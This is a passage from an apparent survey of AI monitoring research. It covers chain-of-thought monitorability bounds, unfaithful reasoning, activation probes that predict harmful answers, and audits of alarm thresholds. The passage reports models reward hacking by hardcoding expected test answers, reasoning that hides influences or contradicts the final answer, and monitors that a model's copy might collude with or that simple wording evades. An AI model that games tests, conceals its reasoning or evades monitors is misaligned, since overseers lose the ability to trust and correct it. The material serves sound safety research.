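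Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a limit on how much a chain of thought can help. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought, *O* the output, and *Y* the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether the code cheats. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an ideal monitor, they prove that

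gain in accuracy from reading *Z* ≤ √(2 · *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

The bound depends on how closely the reasoning is associated with the property once the prompt is known. It doesn't require the reasoning to have caused the output. The researchers point out that an explanation a model makes up after settling on an answer can still carry information about that answer.

Information about the output in general isn't enough, though. It splits into two parts:

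*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The first part concerns the property of interest, and the second concerns everything else about the output. A chain of thought might reveal which functions a program will contain and how it will be laid out, but nothing about whether it cheats. All its information would then be in the second part and would not help a monitor detect cheating.

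Silence from a monitor can be stronger evidence than an alarm, as it was with METR's detector. Its likelihood ratio was about 26 for an alarm and 0.007 for silence, so with a prior of 1 in 1,000, an alarm would raise the probability to only about 2.5%, while silence would lower it to less than 0.001%. The strength of an alarm as evidence depends mostly on a low false-alarm rate, but the strength of silence depends mostly on high recall, so silence from a monitor that catches 40% of violations can never be very reassuring, however few false alarms it raises.

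The ratios can also drop sharply on new kinds of runs. While METR was developing its detector on runs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the false-alarm rate was 0.05% and recall was 99.7%, a likelihood ratio of nearly 2,000. On new prompts and across all the models, the ratio fell to 26, almost entirely because the false-alarm rate rose. Likewise, the ratio of 200 in the example would hold only for runs like those that produced it.

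### Why the reasoning carries information

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes between a model that needs to reason in writing and one that merely tends to. The need comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, from bottom to top. The calculations for a later token can use results from earlier tokens, but only from lower layers. To send a result from a high layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it again.

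The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can carry out without writing when each step depends on the result of the one before. The model can do many calculations in parallel, but a long enough sequence of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The chain of thought then serves as the model's working memory. People can usually read it because the model learned to write from human language and tends to use words in their ordinary senses.

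This guarantees only that some of the reasoning for a hard task appears in the text. The incriminating part could be easy enough for the model to do without writing it down, or the model might use words in a way that no reader could decode. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also leaves open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. It suggests that many do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but predicts that fewer will as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

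A model may tend to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to, and this can expose misbehaviour it could have carried out without writing anything down. But the tendency might disappear if the model learned that someone was monitoring it, or if developers penalised long chains of thought and so encouraged it to skip steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that monitoring a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

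In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that monitoring had failed in earlier work because models could do the tasks without a chain of thought, which left them free to write a justification for an answer they already had. When the task required written reasoning, monitors did well. METR, working in parallel on different models, reached a similar conclusion. The DeepMind researchers prompted models to reason in their ordinary output, which developers train to be informative, while METR used the separate reasoning of models trained to produce it.

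In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025), one of the position paper's lead authors, calls the case for unfaithfulness "overstated" because researchers have concentrated on tasks that don't need written reasoning. That is a fair criticism of the original hint tests, but they are still relevant because some harmful behaviour is just as easy as copying an answer. METR's examples are flattering a user, taking a job applicant's race or sex into account, and behaving slightly differently during a test.

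Developers may be able to make some of this behaviour harder. A model might tell a lie without writing out any reasoning first. METR suggests questioning two copies of the model separately, so that they would have to coordinate on the same lie, which should take more reasoning.

### A necessary chain of thought can still leave out an influence

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a gap in the argument from need. A model may need to reason in writing to reach its answer without needing to write about what the monitor is looking for. The paper divides the possibilities into levels and illustrates each with a hypothetical case of reward hacking.

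| Level | What written reasoning is needed for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is easy and the model simply writes in the answers that the tests expect |
| 1 | Reaching the output | The model reasons for a long time, finds that it can't solve the task, and then writes in the expected answers without further planning |
| 2 | Handling the monitored property, though perhaps only as a slight bias throughout | The possibility of hacking influences the reasoning, but no part of the reasoning is specifically about it |
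| 3 | A run of consecutive steps mainly about the property | The hack is so complicated that the model has to plan it |

To test the lower levels, they gave models difficult classification tasks. In one, the model received up to 22 facts about a patient and chose among 10 thyroid conditions. For each fact, the researchers compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with the fact in the prompt (*p*₁) and without it (*p*₀). The share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is at least

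*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's age and 40% without it, then age influenced at least a fifth (*R*) of the correct answers. The chain of thought should therefore use age as a reason in at least that share of them. The score for how well the reasoning reveals this influence is the share of correct answers whose reasoning uses age, divided by *R* and capped at 1. If that share were only 2%, the score would be 0.1. OpenAI's monitorability test suite uses the same measure of sensitivity.

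The researchers counted a chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without one. This rules out the explanation Emmons and colleagues had offered, because a model can't justify an answer it hasn't yet reached.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, still left important influences out of its reasoning. In the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and an entry about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. In a second medical task, with 48 possible conditions, the model also underreported the influence of sex and age.

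A further experiment tested whether the model had applied these facts only after finishing its reasoning. The researchers took chains of thought written without the fact, stopped each once the model had settled on an answer, and inserted the fact there. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. The facts must have had most of their influence by changing the reasoning, even though it didn't mention them.

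These results are evidence against any general claim that reasoning can be monitored whenever a task requires it. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a model will reveal a plan it has to work out in writing. Bürger and colleagues think it very likely that Emmons and colleagues tested that situation, and METR's hard clues seem to have tested it too, since the model had to decipher them step by step. The new paper suggests that monitoring will work if the behaviour needs a long enough series of dedicated steps, the reasoning is legible and the model isn't disguising it.

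There is more reason to worry that monitoring will miss a bias than a plot. In Yan and Hewitt's judging task, models learned to favour Gemini's answers but rarely said so, which may be an example of this problem. Sabotage that requires a model to choose a target, write code and cover it up is likely to take more reasoning, though a capable model might manage each step with little.

The evidence comes only from harmless tasks and from models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers also had to assume that any fact with a measurable effect was important enough to mention. Their scoring doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that claimed every fact as an influence would get a perfect score.

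### A monitor can misjudge what it reads

Even a chain of thought that contains the necessary information is useful only to a monitor that understands it. Anwar and colleagues separate two ways in which a real monitor can fall short of an ideal one. An *information gap* arises when the monitor misreads what the reasoning implies about the output. An *elicitation error* arises when it could predict the output correctly but would misjudge whether that output has the property of interest. They prove that

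loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

A developer can reduce the information gap by training the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and output. In principle, using a copy of the model as its own monitor removes this gap, even if the model writes in a private code. But the copy might cooperate with the original. A more capable monitor, or more computing time per case, can reduce the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect this error to be larger than the information gap for current models, which are not very good at writing in such codes.

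In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, for example, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open reasoning models analyse code for security flaws. They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer.

For one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, the jury's label was right 42% of the time, whereas labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that hidden null characters in text would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, but the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow could not happen that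 way. Asking the jury to quote evidence from the code made it reject almost everything. Two human reviewers agreed moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

The jury could see the output, so missing information is unlikely to explain its failures. It had trouble judging security claims. A developer who blamed these failures on unfaithful reasoning might spend months making the reasoning more explicit, when a better monitor or a tool that ran the supposed exploit would have helped more.

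The study doesn't quite show a monitor failing on a faithful chain of thought. Li and colleagues suppressed a direction in DeepSeek-14B's activations that they associated with identifying a vulnerability, and 15 of 59 verdicts changed. Suppressing random directions changed between 5 and 11. They describe this as evidence relevant to faithfulness, but it is fairly weak. Their reasoning supports separating the two properties better than this result does. The jury was also grading technical work, which is harder than spotting a model that writes about evading a test.

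In their second experiment, they gave DeepSeek-14B questions with a false hint from an authority and selected 22 cases, in half of which the hint had changed the model's answer. A monitor classified all 22 correctly, but a rule that checked only whether the final answer matched the hint did too, so the reasoning had added nothing. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 73% of the traces studied, yet seven attempts to find the part of the network responsible for the change all failed. The monitor's perfect score was therefore no evidence that the reasoning described how the model had reached its answer.

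### Clearing a model or finding a cause

Davies and Bearman make faithfulness one of five conditions for monitoring a chain of thought. They warn that a model may justify its answer after the fact, write text that helps it compute but doesn't reflect the computation, or encode hidden information in its choice of words. No single test detects all of these. Researchers can plant hints to find false justifications, alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, and paraphrase it to see whether losing a hidden code lowers performance.

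This is too strict a condition for getting any warning at all. The model in the worked example breaks it in 60% of violations and still produces alarms that raise the odds 200-fold. It is much more reasonable as a condition for relying on the absence of an alarm. A fall in faithfulness may also signal that recall is about to fall, so faithfulness is worth measuring even if alarms still work.

If investigators already think a model is 50% likely to have sabotaged a project, clean reasoning lowers that probability to about 38% at the rates in the example, which is still too high to clear the model. To bring it below 1%, the monitor would need to catch roughly 99% of such sabotage. Investigators would also need to know that this figure held for a model that might be trying to avoid detection.

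Checking more runs may not help. If a model broke the rule in ten runs, and each had an independent 40% chance of revealing it, all ten would look clean only about 0.6% of the time. But the 40% could mean that the model always reveals some kinds of violation and never reveals others, in which case ten clean runs would be no more reassuring than one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hint results suggest this problem is realistic, since the model acknowledged the professor's opinion in 60% of cases and the grading code in none. Averaging the two rates would hide the fact that the model's silence about the grading code was no evidence that it hadn't used it.

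Faithfulness also matters when someone wants to know why a model did something. Suppose a coding model cheats and cites a broken test as the reason in its chain of thought. The warning is valid even if that explanation is false, and staff can discard the code. But if a flaw in the training reward caused the cheating, repairing the test won't stop the model from cheating elsewhere.

Li and colleagues apply a similar distinction to a university that uses an AI tutor. On their evidence, the university could use a monitor to flag answers swayed by a false appeal to authority, at least in cases like those tested. But it could not present the tutor's reasoning to students as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

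Researchers often treat a chain of thought as that kind of account. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 papers that used chains of thought and found that 244 also presented them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 16 of 42 among papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 among those on autonomous systems. A doctor reading the reasoning from the thyroid task would not have known that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis.

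To find a cause, a developer can change the suspected factor and run the model again. Bürger and colleagues did this by removing one fact at a time from a prompt. They sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought for each version of the prompt, because a single changed answer could be due to chance. The experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised AI chips in total, and could show only how often a fact mattered across many runs, not whether it mattered in any particular run.

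## Predicting an unsafe answer before the reasoning ends

A model's reasoning can leave something out, as in the hint experiments, or suggest an answer that the model doesn't go on to give. For example, a model may write that a request is illegal and that it should refuse, then answer it in full. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether a monitor could predict whether a model would give a harmful answer. In the latest version of the paper, from October 2025, a linear probe on the model's activations beat the best text-based monitors by an average of 13 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100.

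### Making the examples

The first version, from July 2025, describes five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three belong to the s1.1 series, whose developers trained existing models on 1,000 science and maths examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The other two, based on Qwen and Llama, were trained on 800,000 examples. Such training improves reasoning but weakens the refusals the original models had learned, so these models often comply with harmful requests.

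The requests came from three public test sets: StrongReject (313 prompts), SORRY-Bench (450) and HarmBench (200). A typical request is for advice on smuggling drugs across a border without getting caught. Chan and colleagues used the automated judge supplied with each set to label answers as harmful or safe. Refusals counted as safe.

In the main experiments, the model wrote a chain of thought of up to 500 tokens for each request. The researchers cut it off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. At each cut, they made the model answer immediately, and the judge labelled that answer. A 500-token chain of thought has about 33 sentences, so the StrongReject prompts produced 10,263 examples for the smallest s1.1 model. Examples from the same prompt are very similar, but the researchers tested the probe only on prompts that were not in its training data.

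The probe used the last layer's activations at the final token of each sentence. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, reduced them to 50 numbers before the logistic regression. The probe worked with as few as 50 training examples.

### The probe against readers of the text

F1 combines two rates. Chan and colleagues treated safe answers as the class to find, so precision (*P*) is the share of answers the monitor calls safe that really are safe, and *R* is the share of safe answers that it calls safe:

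F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for the smallest s1.1 model. ModernBERT is a small language model that the researchers trained to predict the label from the text. GPT-4.1-nano is a small OpenAI model that they prompted for the same task. The harmfulness classifiers are the test sets' own judges, applied to the reasoning instead of the answer.

| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
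|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harmfulness classifier | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Seven computer science graduate students also tried the task on 60 examples. Those who had seen 100 labelled examples averaged an F1 of 52, and those who hadn't averaged 57. With so few readers, this difference could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was 76% and 78%, respectively. About 73% of the full StrongReject set was unsafe, so a reader who called every answer unsafe would have been nearly as accurate on a similar mix. The probe scored higher than both groups and two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

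An F1 of 69 is still modest for an alarm. If 270 of 1,000 answers were safe and the probe's precision and *R* were both 69%, it would catch 646 of the 730 unsafe answers (88% recall) but also flag 84 of the 270 safe ones (a 31% false-alarm rate), giving a likelihood ratio just under 3. Other combinations of precision and *R* give the same F1, so the true rates may differ. Every prompt in the test was harmful, so the safe cases were refusals, and the results don't show how often the probe would flag an ordinary conversation.

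The probe's lead also depends on the measure. PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises performance across all thresholds instead of at one. On StrongReject, the best text classifier and the probe compared as follows.

| Model | F1: text | F1: probe | PR-AUC: text | PR-AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
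| s1.1-32B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

The probe had a higher F1 than the text classifier for every model, but its PR-AUC was clearly higher only for s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B. Its PR-AUC was barely higher for s1.1-14B and lower for both R1 models, though only slightly for R1-Qwen-7B. For these last three models, a better threshold might have removed much of the text classifier's disadvantage in F1.

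Some of the text monitors were also at a disadvantage, because the harmfulness classifiers had been trained to judge finished answers rather than predict them, and OpenAI's policies prevented the researchers from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the examples used to train the probe. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared monitors on seven other tasks involving reasoning text and found that even a simple classifier based on word frequencies beat prompted language models on average. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from training on labelled examples rather than from using activations.

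### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

According to the revised paper, most of the gap between the probe and the text classifiers is due to "performative CoTs", in which the reasoning consistently contradicts the final answer as it progresses. In one example, an s1.1 model concluded in its reasoning that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, but then gave harmful instructions.

A model can conclude in its reasoning that it should refuse, then give a harmful answer. A reader naturally takes that conclusion for a decision, and reading more of the reasoning makes the mistake worse because each new sentence supports the wrong prediction. The reader can't simply reverse the prediction, since much the same sentences come before genuine refusals. The students reported no consistent connection between the outcome and either the length of the reasoning or words like "illegal". Readers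 can also make the opposite mistake when a model plans a harmful answer and then refuses.

The probe learned which activations tended to come before each outcome, so it can predict compliance even when the reasoning text favours refusal. Since the performative cases account for most of its lead over the text classifiers, the probe must have been right about many that they got wrong. But those cases are defined by misleading text, so text classifiers were bound to do badly on them, which makes a large gap there less impressive.

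Training on maths and science may have taught these models to write long deliberations without teaching them to refuse when they conclude that they should. This is a simpler explanation than that the model is pretending, as the word "performative" may suggest.

### How much time the warning gives

Chan and colleagues gave the probe only the first part of the reasoning and had it predict whether the final answer would be unsafe. For the smallest s1.1 model, F1 rose in a nearly straight line, from about 50 with none of the reasoning to 75–80 with all of it. For the two models trained on the larger DeepSeek-R1 set, F1 levelled off. The researchers concluded that reliable prediction takes about half of the reasoning. For the smallest s1.1 model, a straight line would put F1 at 62–65 at the halfway point, still above the roughly 50 that text classifiers reached with the full reasoning.

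A 4,000-token chain of thought averages 239 sentences, so a warning at the halfway point comes about 120 sentences before the end. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, that leaves 40 seconds to intervene. With a 500-token limit, it leaves five seconds, which is enough time for an automatic block or a second model to act, but not for a person. A probe that checks after every sentence could warn earlier, but in the longer case it would also have 239 chances to raise a false alarm, and the published scores are for a single check.

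An operator can often hold back a chat answer until the reasoning is complete and then use the most accurate score. Stopping halfway mainly saves computation, but it can also limit the harmful material users see if the reasoning is visible to them, since these models often put such material there as well.

Chan and colleagues also trained separate probes for particular distances, such as predicting the answer 50 sentences ahead after seeing 30. These probes did worse than the one trained on answers given immediately after the reasoning. The researchers took this as a sign that the model's decision may be largely settled early. But each prompt gives only one example for any exact distance, so the specialised probes may have had too little data.

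### When the outcome is settled

The score of 50 with no reasoning suggests that the request partly predicts the outcome. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined this in four other open models, using both harmless and harmful requests. A probe on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. A classifier given only the first word as text did little better than chance. If the outcome is this predictable from the start, a monitor may not need the reasoning, and it would be useful to test how well a classifier could predict the outcome from the prompt alone.

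A good prediction doesn't prove that the outcome is fixed, so the researchers tested that separately. They cut the reasoning at several points and sampled eight final answers from each. If *q* is the share of refusals among those answers, then

variation = average of 4*q*(1 − *q*)

This measure is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. After only 20% of the reasoning, it was below 0.2 for every model, roughly what a 95–5 split would give. Turning reasoning on still changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. But no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones.

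Ri and colleagues then looked for places where the text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance. They sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. At about 74% of the switches, at least 95% of the answers were already on one side. This could explain the performative cases in the earlier study, in which the text may keep weighing both options after the answer is effectively fixed. However, the two studies used different models, and nobody seems to have run this test on the s1.1 series.

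Models settle on answers to other kinds of question later in their reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two small Qwen models after the first step of their reasoning on school maths problems. The models already had the right answer in fewer than 5% of the cases that they went on to solve. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a case where precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end.

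*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found both patterns in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy factual questions, a probe could identify the final answer far earlier than a text monitor, while hard science questions seemed to require real reasoning. The paper also uses the word "performative", but for a model that keeps reasoning without disclosing that it is already confident of its answer. Such reasoning need not contradict the answer. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed greatly, whereas most of the wavering that Ri and colleagues studied happened when the answer was already largely settled.

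Deciding whether to refuse may be more like recalling a fact than solving a maths problem. If so, activations give the earliest warning on the easy decisions for which the written reasoning is least dependable. When the model has to work out a harmful answer step by step, the probe would probably give less advance warning, but the written reasoning would contain more evidence for a reader to find.

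### From prediction to intervention

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their result could be only a correlation. The probe might detect that a request resembles those the model usually refuses, even if that resemblance does not affect the model's decision in this case.

Researchers can test whether activations influence an answer by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports such a test. In the models it studied, a linear probe could predict the final answer from the activations just before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. According to the full paper, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), the researchers calculated the difference between the average activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers. Pushing the activations along this direction flipped more than half of the answers.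 This is stronger evidence than prediction alone that the activations influence the answer, but the tests used ordinary questions, not harmful requests.

The test also covered only single answers to harmful prompts. In a long agent task, the harmful step may depend on a file or web page that the agent hasn't opened yet, and no probe can detect a decision before the model has the information that prompts it. The nearest evidence is about individual tool calls. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a probe accurately predicted GPT-OSS-20B's actions before the model began to write. The probe's accuracy dipped early in the reasoning and recovered towards the end, so an operator can't assume a slightly later check will be more accurate.

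Chan and colleagues proposed stopping harmful responses early but did not test the idea. *Reasoning Theater* tested early stopping for efficiency. When the probe was confident, the model skipped the rest of its reasoning and answered, which saved up to 80% of tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. The same procedure would not prevent harm, because a model about to comply with a harmful request would comply sooner. A safety system would have to replace the answer with a refusal or pass the case to another monitor.

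When the probe is wrong, replacing an answer can block a harmless request. Ri and colleagues found that existing methods for making reasoning models safer largely made them refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A trial of early stopping would therefore need to count harmless requests blocked as well as harmful answers prevented. To control some of the errors, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a warning rule from examples with known outcomes and puts provable bounds on a probe's error. These bounds generally hold only while new cases resemble those examples, and people trying to get past a safety system have an incentive to send requests that differ from them.

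## Probes for high-stakes conversations: good ranking, weak alarms

A probe can look for conversations in which a mistake would matter, instead of predicting what a model will do next. McKenzie and colleagues built such probes for Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model. They call a conversation high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's answers or actions could have serious real-world consequences, for instance when a user wants medical or investment advice. In October 2026, Gao published an audit of whether probes like these can support an alarm with a fixed limit on false alarms. The probes ranked cases fairly well, but none of the alarms met the audit's requirements.

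A high-stakes flag is a weaker warning than a sentence about cheating in a model's chain of thought, because there may be nothing wrong with the flagged conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared their stakes labels with five tests of deception by Llama-3.3-70B. As the stakes rose, deception became more common in two tests, became less common in one, and showed no clear pattern in the other two. The flag is therefore better suited to choosing which conversations to monitor closely than to catching a model misbehaving.

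### Invented conversations for training, real ones for testing

GPT-4o wrote the training data. It first invented pairs of situations on the same topic, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In the first situation of one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is discharging untreated waste into the sea. In the other, a teacher tries to revive interest in a school composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone might send in each situation, varying the language, tone, length and style. Finally, it rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded messages rated 4 to 7 and those GPT-4o was unsure about, which left about 8,000.

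Certain words revealed the label, such as "crisis" in high-stakes messages and "minor" in low-stakes ones, so the researchers removed the messages that depended most on them. A classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data, but a similar one did far worse than the probes on the test data, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary.

The test data came from six existing collections: conversations with an AI assistant, medical reports, dialogues between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, and conversations in which a model uses tools. The last collection was synthetic and the others came from people. GPT-4o also labelled this data, and human reviewers agreed with its labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. The researchers again removed ambiguous cases and made each test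 set half high-stakes. This makes the test easier than ordinary traffic, where high-stakes conversations may be rare and an operator can't leave out ambiguous cases.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A linear probe produces a score for each token, *s* = *w·a*, but an operator needs one score for the whole conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining, or pooling, the token scores. The last column of the table shows each method's result for a 200-token message in which one token before the end scores 10 and the rest score 0.

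| Method | Score for the conversation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Score of the final token | 0 |
| Mean | Average of all token scores | 0.05 |
| Maximum of rolling means | Highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens | 0.25 |
| Softmax | Weighted average, with weights proportional to exp(*s*/5) | 0.36 |
| Maximum | Highest token score | 10 |
| Attention | Weighted average of *v·a*, with weights proportional to exp(*q·a*) | Depends on *q* and *v* |

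The attention probe learns two sets of weights. One, *v*, scores how high-stakes each token seems, and the other, *q*, determines how much that token counts. In one of the researchers' examples, the word "jammer" received a high-stakes score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The max probe worked fairly well on doctor-patient dialogues, where individual words may be enough to reveal the stakes.

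### Cheap ranking and a first screen

The Llama-3.3-70B probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six test sets, compared with over 0.99 on new synthetic messages. Probes on two smaller models scored 0.887 and 0.913. These results are close to those of separate language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best monitor was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify the conversation. The paper gives its AUROC as 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another, both higher than the probe's.

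The probe's main advantage is that it needs little compute. An attention probe uses about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, a millionth of the roughly 16 billion used by an 8-billion-parameter monitor. A company that applied the probe to another model's conversations would lose this advantage, because it would also have to run Llama-3.3-70B.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. If 1% of conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct. That could be accurate enough for choosing which conversations to send to a second monitor, the use McKenzie and colleagues intended.

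Some of the errors were easy to provoke. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss a high-stakes request if the request contained a phrase like "responsible money laundering" or came after something harmless, such as a plan for three days in Barcelona.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, in which the probe scored every conversation and a language model scored only those whose probe scores were closest to the median. For those conversations, they averaged the two scores. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor scored 40% of the conversations, the cascade performed as well as that monitor did when it scored all of them. The probe and the language models seemed to make different mistakes, since even some language models that performed worse than the probe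 improved its results.

Choosing the middle scores makes sense when half the cases are high-stakes, because the median then falls near the boundary between the two groups. If only 1% were high-stakes, the language model would mostly check ordinary conversations, while the probe's highest scores, including most of its false alarms, would go unchecked. The researchers say they wouldn't recommend this selection rule for a deployed system. There, a flag would send the conversation for further processing, as it does in the cascades that Anthropic and Google now use in products. Even with a false-alarm rate of 30%, such a screen would mean that about 70% of ordinary conversations didn't need to go to the second monitor.

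### Fixing the threshold before the test

Gao's audit covered four tasks. The first used McKenzie and colleagues' data. The second was to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. The third used AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an agent reads tool output containing an attacker's instructions, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. In the fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operated customer-management software in a browser, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would fail its task.

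For each task, Gao trained one monitor on the visible text, one on activations and one on both. Gao used separate calibration cases to choose a threshold, with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within a limit of 5% or 10%. Gao then applied the threshold unchanged to the test cases. The table shows recall, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

| Task and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
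|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: text | 0.940 | 38% (0.3%) | 67% (5.0%) |
| High stakes: activations | 0.945 | 50% (1.0%) | 65% (2.0%) |
| High stakes: both | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| Refusal: text | 0.899 | 61% (4.7%) | 74% (11.8%) |
| Refusal: activations | 0.934 | 72% (1.8%) | 78% (8.7%) |
| Refusal: both | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo: text | 0.786 | 5% (2.7%) | 58% (20.0%) |
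| AgentDojo: activations | 0.803 | 5% (0%) | 53% (18.7%) |
| AgentDojo: both | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20.0%) |

ST-WebAgentBench isn't in the table because Gao had too few calibration cases to set either threshold, although the activation monitor's AUROC was 0.874.

Gao required at least 80% recall at both false-alarm budgets for the project, and no monitor reached it, though another operator might accept less. On the high-stakes task, the combined monitor caught 64% of positive cases while using only a fraction of its 5% budget. Dividing 64% by the actual false-alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 100, which would make the monitor a strong alarm. But that rate seems to rest on only two false alarms among 302 low-stakes cases, so it is very uncertain.

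That test was probably also one of the easier ones. Gao's rates match a test of 604 cases, the size of McKenzie and colleagues' collection of medical reports, and the statistical analysis grouped the cases by medical specialty, so Gao probably used that collection. McKenzie and colleagues' own probes had low recall at a 1% false-alarm rate on every collection except this one.

Gao is the audit's only author, and the accompanying code recalculates the results from saved scores without rerunning the models. The high-stakes and refusal tests were retrospective, because Gao had seen earlier results on the same data. Both agent tests monitored a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests had also appeared in the training data, though recall at the 5% budget was almost the same on the rest, at 71%.

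### How a high AUROC can hide a weak alarm

A monitor's AUROC is its average recall over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of that range, so a monitor could catch no unsafe cases at those rates and still have an AUROC as high as 0.95. If all the unsafe cases receive the same score, and 8% of safe cases score higher and the rest score lower, the AUROC is 0.92, but any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe case also flags at least 8% of the safe ones.

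Something similar can happen with real detectors. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals to find prompts designed to get past its safeguards. For one kind of attack, a detector had an AUROC of 0.942, but its recall was 11% at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%. An operator who limited false alarms to 5% would have caught at most 11% of those attacks.

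Choosing a monitor by AUROC can also mean choosing one that misses more attacks when false alarms must be rare. On Llama-3-8B, the detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.962, caught 17% of attacks when the researchers set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate. A simple linear probe with an AUROC of 0.938 caught 42%, the best result at that rate for any internal detector on any of the four models.

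Gao produced a similar reversal on the refusal task by training a probe to rank cases well only where the false-alarm rate was below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The experiment was exploratory and used data Gao had already examined. Training for a 5% limit reduced recall from 72% to 57%, so developers can't assume that training for the intended range will help.

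### Repeated checks

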